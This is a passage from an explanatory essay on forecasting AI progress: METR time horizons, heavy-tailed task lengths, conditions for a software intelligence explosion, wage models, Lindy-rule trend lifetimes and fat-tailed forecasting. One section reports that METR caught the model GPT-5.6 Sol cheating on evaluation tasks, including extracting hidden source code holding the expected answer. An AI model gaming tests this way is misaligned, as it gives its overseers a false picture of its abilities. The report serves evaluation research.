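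Even perfect measurements of METR's tasks would not show how much real work lies in very long tasks. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and had no reason to match the mix of long and short tasks in a real laboratory. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic staff divided the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted them by the time people spend on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. This is closer to a census, but Anthropic published only aggregate results, so nobody outside the company can use them to estimate the share of work in very long tasks.

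A census would still need a rule for where one task ends and the next begins. METR counts only coherent units of work that people can't easily split up, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a year-long software project might consist of separable pieces. Deciding how to divide the project and fitting the pieces together could still be a very long task, but it might take only a small part of the hours. Better ways of dividing up work would then reduce the share of work in very long tasks, even if the models didn't improve.

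### The conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli built his model to study AI research, where automation could speed up further automation. The model has two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. One concerns capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The other concerns efficiency, which is how much research output a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

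Efficiency and capability gains cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do with very little compute, but the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread across more tasks, so total AI labour does not grow.

Both conditions depend on a return, the number of times something doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above one, each doubling of effort yields more than enough to support the next, so progress accelerates. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives a return of 1.07. Both rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.86 means that staff numbers multiply by about 2.4 each year.

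The capability condition concerns the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output, even when AI labour is unlimited. The ceiling is proportional to R^(−1/(1−σ)), where R is the human-only share and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, halving R raises the ceiling about sixfold. The return is

α·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R) = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

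Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles every 131 days, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. The factor s limits horizon growth to the share that comes from better software, because an explosion has to happen without extra compute. With compute fixed, the horizon would double about every 285 days.

Both returns are above one, so at face value an explosion would occur, but the margins of error are wide. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return. Both returns were above one in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects how he chose the ranges. He thinks data this noisy can't support a precise probability, even if the model is right.

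Setting the capability return to one and solving for α shows how heavy the tail would have to be to prevent an explosion:

α = (0.39 × 0.86) / (0.46 × 1.93) ≈ 0.38.

With the other inputs at their baseline values, the capability condition therefore fails only if α is below about 0.38. All of Tadepalli's estimates are above that threshold. Counting METR's tasks implies an α of 0.74, which is also above it and gives a return of about 2, but GDPval implies an α of 0.34, which is below it and gives a return of 0.9.

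The threshold depends on the other inputs. If progress on one research task can't make up at all for a lack of progress on another (σ = 0), α has to exceed 0.97. An α of 1.31 still passes, but 0.74 does not. With the slower doubling time of 196 days and the baseline σ, the threshold is 0.57, just above Tadepalli's lowest estimate.

In the simulations, efficiency was the lower of the two returns 80% of the time. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning α would remove only 2%. The tail matters so little there partly because Tadepalli keeps α at 0.52 or above. His main source for efficiency progress, based on the falling price of running models, gives 1.17 a year, but the scale-independent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified give only 0.09. At that rate the efficiency return would be about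 0.1, and no tail of task lengths could produce an explosion.

With a Pareto tail, people always do some share of the research. An explosion is still possible in this model because the ceiling can keep rising as that share shrinks. The need for compute to run experiments could prevent an explosion, but the model leaves it out. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, so it omits an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

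Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The result also does not test Tadepalli's conditions. According to METR, faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute was not fixed, and a one-time doubling of speed may not lead to further acceleration.

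### Whether people always have work left

The same question about the tail arises for the whole economy. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all the tasks in human work by complexity, ideally measured by the computation a machine needs. In its model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If complexity has an upper bound, machines can eventually do everything, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If complexity is unbounded, wages can rise forever when the tail is thick enough, but they eventually collapse when it is thin, even though some tasks always remain for people.

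In their model, tasks complement each other, so growing output requires more of the tasks that only people can do. This raises wages. As machines take over more tasks, however, the same number of workers crowd into fewer of them, which lowers wages. While labour is still scarce, the model's equations give a wage of

w = (Y·R/L)^(1/σ),

where Y is output, R is the share of tasks that only people can do, L is the number of workers, and σ again measures substitution between tasks. With a fixed workforce, wages rise only if output grows faster than R shrinks. Once automation has gone far enough relative to the stock of capital, workers spill over into tasks that machines can also do, and the wage falls to the return on the equivalent amount of capital.

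Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios. When task complexity has a Pareto tail, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and output and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. When complexity is bounded and full automation arrives after 20 years or after five, output grows about ten times as fast, but wages collapse. In another scenario, an initial burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse after the burst and recover only when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

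If the whole economy followed METR's trend, the tail would have to be extremely thick to keep wages from falling. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, R would fall by 92% a year at α = 1.31 and by 63% at α = 0.52. To keep wages level, output would have to grow more than 12-fold each year in the first case and 2.7-fold in the second. With output growing at 3% a year, wages would rise only if α were below about 0.015.

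That calculation is deliberately extreme. METR's trend is for software tasks, and companies take time to adopt new technology. If the horizon for the economy as a whole doubled only once in ten years, 3% growth would be enough for any α below 0.43. Whether a long tail of hard tasks is thick enough to protect wages therefore depends on the pace of automation, and anyone who argues that it is needs to estimate both the thickness and the pace.

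Korinek and Suh mention a simple argument for the bounded case, which is that the human brain has finite computing power. No task that people now do can require more computation than people can perform, at least if machines could use equally good methods. But we could know that complexity has an upper bound without knowing when machines will reach it. Societies might also choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do every task.

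### Whether long tasks are the hard ones

Tadepalli's calculation works only if task length is a good guide to difficulty for AI. OpenAI's internal data suggest that length matters, but that much of the difficulty depends on other things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

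Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through each pair of success rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are very rough because each curve has only two points, but they imply a doubling about every five months, not far from METR's trend. The horizons themselves are much shorter than those METR measured, which had reached the 16-hour limit of its task suite by May. If growth is similar, a gap of that size delays automation by about three doublings, or a year, but doesn't change the fraction of remaining work that each doubling removes.

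Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He argues that at 80% reliability, the horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Four months is a short period, and horizons at 80% may not grow at the same rate as those at 50%. But if he is right, the horizon for real research takes longer than 131 days to double, and every date calculated above is too early.

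Part of the gap comes from what METR tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses differences from real work that METR acknowledges, including automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few tasks on which a single mistake has serious consequences. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and Tadepalli reports that the average task has only 3.2.

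Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes tasks that require more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

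Such tasks could set a minimum on the share of work left to humans. Suppose judgements of this kind take up 10% of research hours, spread over tasks of all lengths, and a longer time horizon doesn't help models make them. The human share would then stop falling at 10%, no matter how light the tail of task lengths is. If models improve at judgement for other reasons, this minimum will fall too, but we won't be able to tell when from the time horizon.

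In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, accepts extrapolating from present performance only for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. To judge the difficulty of other tasks, he would start from the resources the human brain uses. He points to a 2016 table of AI abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng. An extrapolation from that table would have missed question answering, programming and mathematics, which were not in it and all became central within a decade.

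Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and uses about 10^24 operations to learn over 30 years. AI developers can already match both, and on most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He assumes that developers will find one after using between about 10^30 and 10^45 operations of total research compute, and that each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 tenfold increases, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

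The 20% depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are equally likely, which no data support. Erdil's argument about the order of automation is more useful. He expects AI to match people first where it has more data and where human brains have no especially efficient algorithm. By that standard, scientific reasoning may be easier to automate than seeing and moving, even though a scientific problem can take months and picking up an unfamiliar object takes seconds. The last tasks left to people could then be short, and an AI with a time horizon of several months might still be unable to do them.

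## How long a growth trend can be expected to last

All the dates calculated from METR's trend assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Nothing grows exponentially forever, so a forecaster also has to estimate how long the growth will last. If the lifetimes of trends have a heavy tail, a trend that has lasted for years will probably last for years more, but if trends wear out as car tyres do, the longer a trend has lasted, the less time it probably has left.

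### The S-curve that turned in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that AI's growth had already begun to slow. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art on its original task suite, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the models' 50% horizons h by release date d:

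h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀))).

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and d₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to flatten. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but the inflection point in that fit was far in the future.

The difference comes partly from the scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 10% error on a two-minute horizon, and the last few models determine almost the whole curve. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in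 minutes.

A ceiling is also very hard to locate while the horizon is still far below it. The sigmoid equals a pure exponential multiplied by (1 − h/K), where h is the horizon and K is its ceiling. When the horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, the two curves differ by only 1%, far less than the error in any measured horizon. The data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling 100 times the present horizon from one 10,000 times as high.

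Later models exceeded the fitted ceiling, which is twice the value at the supposed inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its task suite by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion only brings it to about seven hours. Claude Mythos, the last model on METR's plot when Nguyen and Fithian reproduced it in October 2026, had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

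Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The base sigmoid reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning sigmoid was projected to reach its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the components level off one by one, and stops growing after the last. In this model, rapid growth can continue only if developers keep finding new components as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

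The two-part model gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026, so results from the first half of the year could not distinguish between them. Those results were higher than either projection. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised horizon would have given about 6.5 hours in February, roughly half of what Opus 4.6 achieved. Epoch's Capabilities Index also kept rising at its usual pace until September, which is some evidence against a plateau that summer.

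According to the paper's abstract, the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term. The paper is more cautious later, calling continued exponential growth plausible and presenting the sigmoid as an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. It also warns that its models have more parameters than METR's and have not been tested on new data. The cautious version is still sound, because 15 horizons could neither rule out a plateau nor establish one.

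### Alexander's default of seven more years

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but not that it must do so just when somebody analyses it. For example, United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters predicted the same of solar installations year after year. Alexander picked these examples because the forecasts were wrong, so they show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. One could make a similar list of trends that people extrapolated too far.

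Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. Epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow if they know how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it. Without such knowledge, he recommends the Lindy rule as a default. He dates the current era of AI growth from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. He thinks anyone who expects AI to level off before some alarming point should either present a causal model or explain why this default doesn't apply.

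The 22% follows from a Pareto distribution of lifetimes with α = 1. Its survival function is S(x) = m/x, so a trend that has reached age T lasts at least t more years with probability S(T + t)/S(T) = T/(T + t). The minimum lifetime m cancels out. The chance that the trend ends within t years is therefore

t/(T + t),

or 2/9 for a seven-year-old trend.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning a distribution of lifetimes. Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott saw nothing special about the date of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence, which would mean it had between 2 years 8 months and 24 years left. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

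Suppose that somebody observes a trend after it has completed a fraction u of its life, and that every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A trend of age T then has a total life of T/u. It ends within t more years if u is above T/(T + t), which has probability t/(T + t). Gott usually gave 95% intervals, in which the remaining life is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. For AI's seven years of growth, that is between nine weeks and 273 years.

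### What the choice of α hides

Alexander's argument does not require α to equal 1. For any Pareto distribution of trend lifetimes, the chance that a trend that has lasted T years will end within the next t years is 1 − (T/(T + t))^α. The table applies this formula to a seven-year-old trend and includes a trend with a constant hazard rate for comparison. The last column gives the median further growth of a quantity that doubles every seven months until the trend ends.

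| Lifetimes of trends | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 10 years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Median further growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | 22% | 59% | 7 years | infinite | 4,096 times |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 40% | 83% | 2.9 years | 7 years | 31 times |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 53% | 93% | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 9 times |
| Constant hazard of 1/7 a year | 25% | 76% | 4.9 years | 7 years | about 320 times |

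A heavier tail makes growth likely to last longer. Lowering α from 2 to 1 a little more than doubles the median remaining life, but it raises the median further growth from 31 times to 4,096 times because growth compounds. Uncertainty about the tail of lifetimes therefore leads to much greater uncertainty about how capable AI will be when the growth stops.

Alexander states the rule in two ways. He first says that a process will last on average about as long again as it already has, and later that the median forecast of its remaining time should equal its present age. For a Pareto distribution, the average version holds only if α = 2 and the median version only if α = 1. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that the two are incompatible and that people who use the rule need to choose one. Alexander's 22% follows from the median version, and the average version would give 40%.

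The last row uses a constant hazard rate equal to that of the Pareto with α = 1 at an age of seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 25% with the constant hazard and 22% with the Pareto, so Alexander's short-term figure barely depends on a heavy tail. But the chance that the trend lasts another 70 years is about 1 in 22,000 with the constant hazard and 9% with the Pareto.

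### Whether Gott's argument adds anything

Caves shows that Gott's argument for the rule depends on an assumption about lifetimes, although it seems not to. If you know only that something is in progress, you can treat your position in its life as random. Once you also learn its age, that randomness no longer matters, and you should take your prior distribution of lifetimes, remove every lifetime shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. You get Gott's numbers only if your prior survival function was proportional to 1/x, which is the Pareto with α = 1. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) revisits the criticism and argues that observing something at a random point in its life is compatible with any distribution of lifetimes, so it can't favour this one.

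Gott's rule gives absurd predictions when people do know something about lifetimes. For example, it gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott two-to-one odds. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age, so Gott, staking $1,000 to win $2,000 on each, should have expected a total profit of $3,000.

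People also may not observe trends at random points. A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* notes that far more people are interested in AI timing now than decades ago. If the number of interested people keeps doubling until the end, half of them live within the last doubling. A randomly chosen observer should then expect the end much sooner than Gott's rule suggests. This inference depends on how one counts observers, and Caves's objection also applies to it, since we know when AI research began.

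### Trends that age

Ord provides a better foundation for the Lindy rule. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate k, but nobody knows its value, and every value between 0 and some maximum H is equally likely. Averaging the survival function e^(−kx) over these values gives

S(x) = (1 − e^(−Hx))/(Hx),

which approaches 1/(Hx) as x grows. This is a power-law tail with α = 1. As with the mixed batch of light bulbs, the trend gets no sturdier with age, but its survival is evidence that its hazard rate was low all along.

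The same reasoning works if trends become more likely to end as they age. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to age raised to the power β, and only its scale is unknown, the tail index is 1 + β. A hazard rate proportional to age therefore gives α = 2, which implies the 40% chance that AI's growth ends within two years. This weakens the Lindy effect but does not remove it. But if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for elderly people, Ord shows that the heavy tail disappears. It also disappears eventually if the hazard rate has a minimum above zero. Physical limits almost certainly impose such a minimum on exponential growth, so the infinite mean at α = 1 should not be taken literally.

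AI's growth has an obvious way of ageing, because it uses exponentially growing resources. Suppose that the trend ends when computing power reaches some unknown limit, and that this limit has a Pareto tail with an index of 0.2, which is extremely heavy. If developers use four times as much computing power each year, the chance of the trend lasting another year is 4^(−0.2), or 76%, however old it is. The chance of it ending within two years is 43%. Time grows with the logarithm of computing power, and the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail, so a heavy tail in computing power becomes an exponential tail in years. Uncertainty about the index would restore some of the Lindy effect, by Ord's mechanism, but a belief that the limit might be very distant is not enough by itself.

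Caves concludes that Gott's rule suits only phenomena with no known time scale. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. A constant hazard rate based on a 60-year time scale gives 13%, and one that falls with age but still reflects that time scale gives 31%. AI has time scales too, including how long it takes to build power plants and chip factories, and how many years investors can keep increasing their spending. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect that scaling could continue at its present rate for another few years. Their forecasts are more informative than the age of the trend, and Alexander offers the Lindy rule mainly to people who distrust such models.

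### When the clock starts

The rule's estimate also depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. Alexander mentions that one could count from GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, rather than from 2019. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 18%. It would be about 55% counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and 3% counting from the founding of the field of AI in 1956.

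Alexander's wording suggests counting from a later date than 2019, since he starts from the last time a trend changed shape. Epoch's index sped up in April 2024, two years before he wrote, which would give an even chance of another change within two years. The rule gives the chance of a change but not its direction, so the next one could be another acceleration. A sceptic who predicts a plateau needs a further reason to expect a slowdown.

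Data on past trends could settle some of this, but nobody seems to have collected the lifetimes of many technological growth trends and fitted a distribution to them. Alexander says he doesn't know what it would mean for AI to follow a Pareto distribution. Individual cases vary widely. The speed record for jet aircraft rose through several generations of engine but has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Processor clock speeds rose for about three decades before stalling in the mid-2000s. The inflation-adjusted price of nails fell by roughly 90% before levelling off in the mid-twentieth century.

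Even these cases have no single lifetime. Each engine type had its own S-curve, much shorter than the rise of the record as a whole, and designers found other ways to make computers faster after clock speeds stalled. Someone compiling a data set would have to decide whether large language models are one trend or several. Short-lived trends rarely become famous, so a list of well-known ones would make lifetimes look too long. Leaving out trends that are still running would make them look too short. The Hill estimator can account for running trends if the analyst divides the number of trends that have ended by the sum of the logarithms for all trends.

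### Seventy years without human-level AI

The Lindy rule also applies to events that have not happened yet, such as fixing a stubborn software bug or, in John D. Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, finishing a late project.

AI research began as a field in 1956 and had not produced human-level AI after 70 years. With T = 70, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of success within the next ten years and a median wait of another 70 years. Applied to the growth since 2019, the rule gives a median of seven more years of growth, enough for a quantity that doubles every seven months to grow 4,096-fold. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because a 16-hour horizon would grow to more than 65,000 hours, or over 30 years of full-time work, decades before AI reached human level. Anyone who applies the rule to only one of them is relying on information that the rule leaves out.

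Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined the second use in detail. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, sets out to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance as equally likely at the outset. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

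m/(n + m + 1).

This is the Lindy rule with one year added to the age. After 64 years of failed attempts to build AGI, it gives a 20% chance of success within the next 16 years, by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The early predictions also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. Using one-month trials instead of one-year trials raises the chance of success within ten years from 91% to 99%.

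His remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year directly. If it is 1 in N, then at his preferred setting for how quickly failures lower it, the formula becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which has the same effect as adding about 300 years to the age of the field. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. Starting from 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance within ten years is 2.6%, compared with 12.5% under the simple rule.

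Most of the answer therefore depends on N, and there is little evidence for its value. Davidson compares AGI with several classes of past achievements. One class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He favours an N between 100 and 1,000, but calls all the arguments for this range fairly weak. In a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a critic objects that AGI has no clear-cut first trial, so there is no sensible probability of success on it.

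The estimate also depends on how trials are defined. Davidson tries defining them by growth in total research effort or in the computing power used to develop AI. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain more trials than earlier periods of the same length. This raises his central estimate from 4% to 8% for research effort and to 15% for computing power. After weighting these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

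Davidson's framework is based only on how many years and how much effort have gone into AGI without success. He deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved greatly since then, but the framework leaves out that evidence too.

His calculation shows that the long record of failure is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. With N = 300, 64 years without AGI lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Within this framework, the failures alone can't justify giving AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036. Anyone who gives it a lower chance must have expected, before the research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

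## What can be forecast when the tail is uncertain

Davidson's answer depends mostly on N, a number for which he found little evidence. Most AI forecasts have the same weakness, because nobody knows the tail index of task lengths or trend lifetimes. A forecaster's uncertainty can also have a heavy tail, which is easy to confuse with a heavy tail in the process being forecast.

City sizes have a heavy tail, and a perfect census would not remove it. But a forecaster can also have heavy-tailed beliefs about something that has only one value, such as the time horizon of a particular AI model. That tail reflects missing evidence, so it shrinks as evidence comes in. For example, METR's confidence intervals for recent models became significantly narrower when it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31.

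### How ignorance produces a heavy tail

Suppose a quantity varies from year to year according to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. A forecaster who knows the mean and standard deviation can calculate that next year's value has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being more than five standard deviations above the mean.

Usually the forecaster has to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from n past values, which may by chance have varied less than usual. To allow for this, the forecaster averages over the standard deviations that could have produced the data. The result is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It looks like a bell curve, but its tail is a power law with α = n − 1.

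| Past values available | Chance that the next value is more than 5 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 190 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Unlimited | 1 in 3.5 million |

The quantity itself is the same in every row, and only the forecaster's knowledge differs.

The effect is much stronger for anything that grows exponentially. If the logarithm of a quantity is normal with an unknown standard deviation, the forecast for the logarithm is a Student t, and the forecast for the quantity has a tail heavier than any power law. The mean of that forecast is infinite, whether it is based on five past values or five hundred. Only some outside limit on the quantity or its growth rate can make the mean finite.

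*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) explains that small errors in a growth rate have a similar effect. Suppose the time horizon is equally likely to double every seven months or every four months for the next three years. It then grows either 35-fold or 512-fold, for an average of 274-fold. A forecaster who instead averages the two growth rates and then calculates the growth gets only 134-fold. If the number of doublings follows an exponential distribution, the horizon has a Pareto tail, and its mean is infinite once the expected number of doublings reaches 1.44.

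### METR's intervals for two recent models

METR's 95% confidence interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. A lognormal distribution with those limits has a median of about 22 hours and a mean 12% higher, so a forecaster would get similar results using either.

The interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is far wider. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

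| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A lognormal with limits of 13 and 11,400 hours has a median of 385 hours and a standard deviation of 1.73 in the natural logarithm. Its mean is about 1,700 hours, which is the median multiplied by e^(1.73²/2), or about 4.5. About 81% of the distribution lies below the mean, so a forecast of the mean would probably be too high.

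METR's estimate of 71 hours is also well below that median. The estimate is about 5 times the lower limit, but the upper limit is about 160 times the estimate, so the interval is skewed even on a logarithmic scale, and a lognormal understates the skew. If 71 hours is the median and each side follows its own lognormal curve, the mean is about 29 times the median. These calculations treat a confidence interval as a distribution of beliefs, which isn't strictly correct, but they show how loosely the interval constrains the average.

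METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may overlook tasks it could have done honestly. The point estimates from these two counting methods differ by a factor of at least 24, and running the same tasks again would fix neither problem.

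METR still believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It therefore gave little credence to the top of its interval, more than five years of full-time work. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

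The interval is also less extreme when converted to calendar time. Going from 13 to 11,400 hours takes just under ten doublings, or a little over three years at four months per doubling. If the trend holds, a forecaster who can't say whether the current horizon is two days or several years of work may still be able to predict to within a few years when models will reach a given horizon.

### Why averages are so hard to estimate

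In a paper about forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, Taleb and colleagues argue that a single number is a poor forecast of any heavy-tailed quantity, because the mean may be infinite or take too many observations to estimate. As a cautious rule, they treat any quantity with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

In a Pareto distribution with an α of about 1.13, the top 20% of items hold 80% of the total. It would take 10^14 observations to estimate the mean of this distribution as reliably as one can estimate the mean of a normal distribution from 30.

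In n draws, values so large that each draw has less than a 1 in n chance of reaching them usually don't appear. With α = 1.13, these missing values account for a fraction n^(−0.13/1.13) of the mean, by the formula for the share held by the largest items.

| Number of draws | Share of the mean that comes from values too rare to expect in the sample |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59% |
| 1 million | 20% |
| 100 trillion | 2.5% |

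Someone with 100 observations has therefore usually seen none of the values that contribute more than half of the mean. The sample average will normally be too low, but far too high on the rare occasions when the sample includes a huge value.

The median does not have this problem. With the same α, 100 draws are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 9%. An insurer can't use it to decide how much money to hold, but it does show which outcome has an even chance of being exceeded. A forecast of AI progress that gives a median and a few other percentiles is therefore more reliable than one that gives an expected value.

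Taleb and colleagues recommend studying the tail itself. They point out that the Dutch build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. The tail index, α, is also much easier to estimate than the mean. When they drew nine random selections of 30 pandemics from a list of 72, the estimates of α stayed fairly stable and were consistent with more rigorous estimates, which put α below 1.

This advice is harder to follow when forecasting AI. Nobody has a list of 72 comparable AI advances, and the published estimates of α for long tasks range from 0.52 to 1.87. A forecaster can still report how the forecast changes over that range, as Tadepalli did in his simulations.

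### Yes-or-no questions and quantities

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, tried to settle some of their differences in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish yes-or-no questions from questions about quantities. Extreme events and model errors barely affect yes-or-no forecasts, since the outcome can only be 0 or 1, but they can ruin a forecast of a quantity with no upper limit.

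A person can be right about how likely an event is and wrong about how large it will be. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The trader's view and bet are consistent because a fall, though less likely, could be much larger than a rise.

Taleb also calculates how much a yes-or-no forecast leaves out. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how likely a loss is to exceed some high threshold K. Under a light tail, losses that exceed K are usually only slightly larger than K, so multiplying K by the probability gives nearly the right expected loss. Under a power law, losses that exceed K average K·α/(α − 1), as with record-breaking ideas in Kortum's model. This is 1.5K at α = 3 but 7.7K at α = 1.15, where multiplying K by the probability would underestimate the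 expected loss nearly eightfold.

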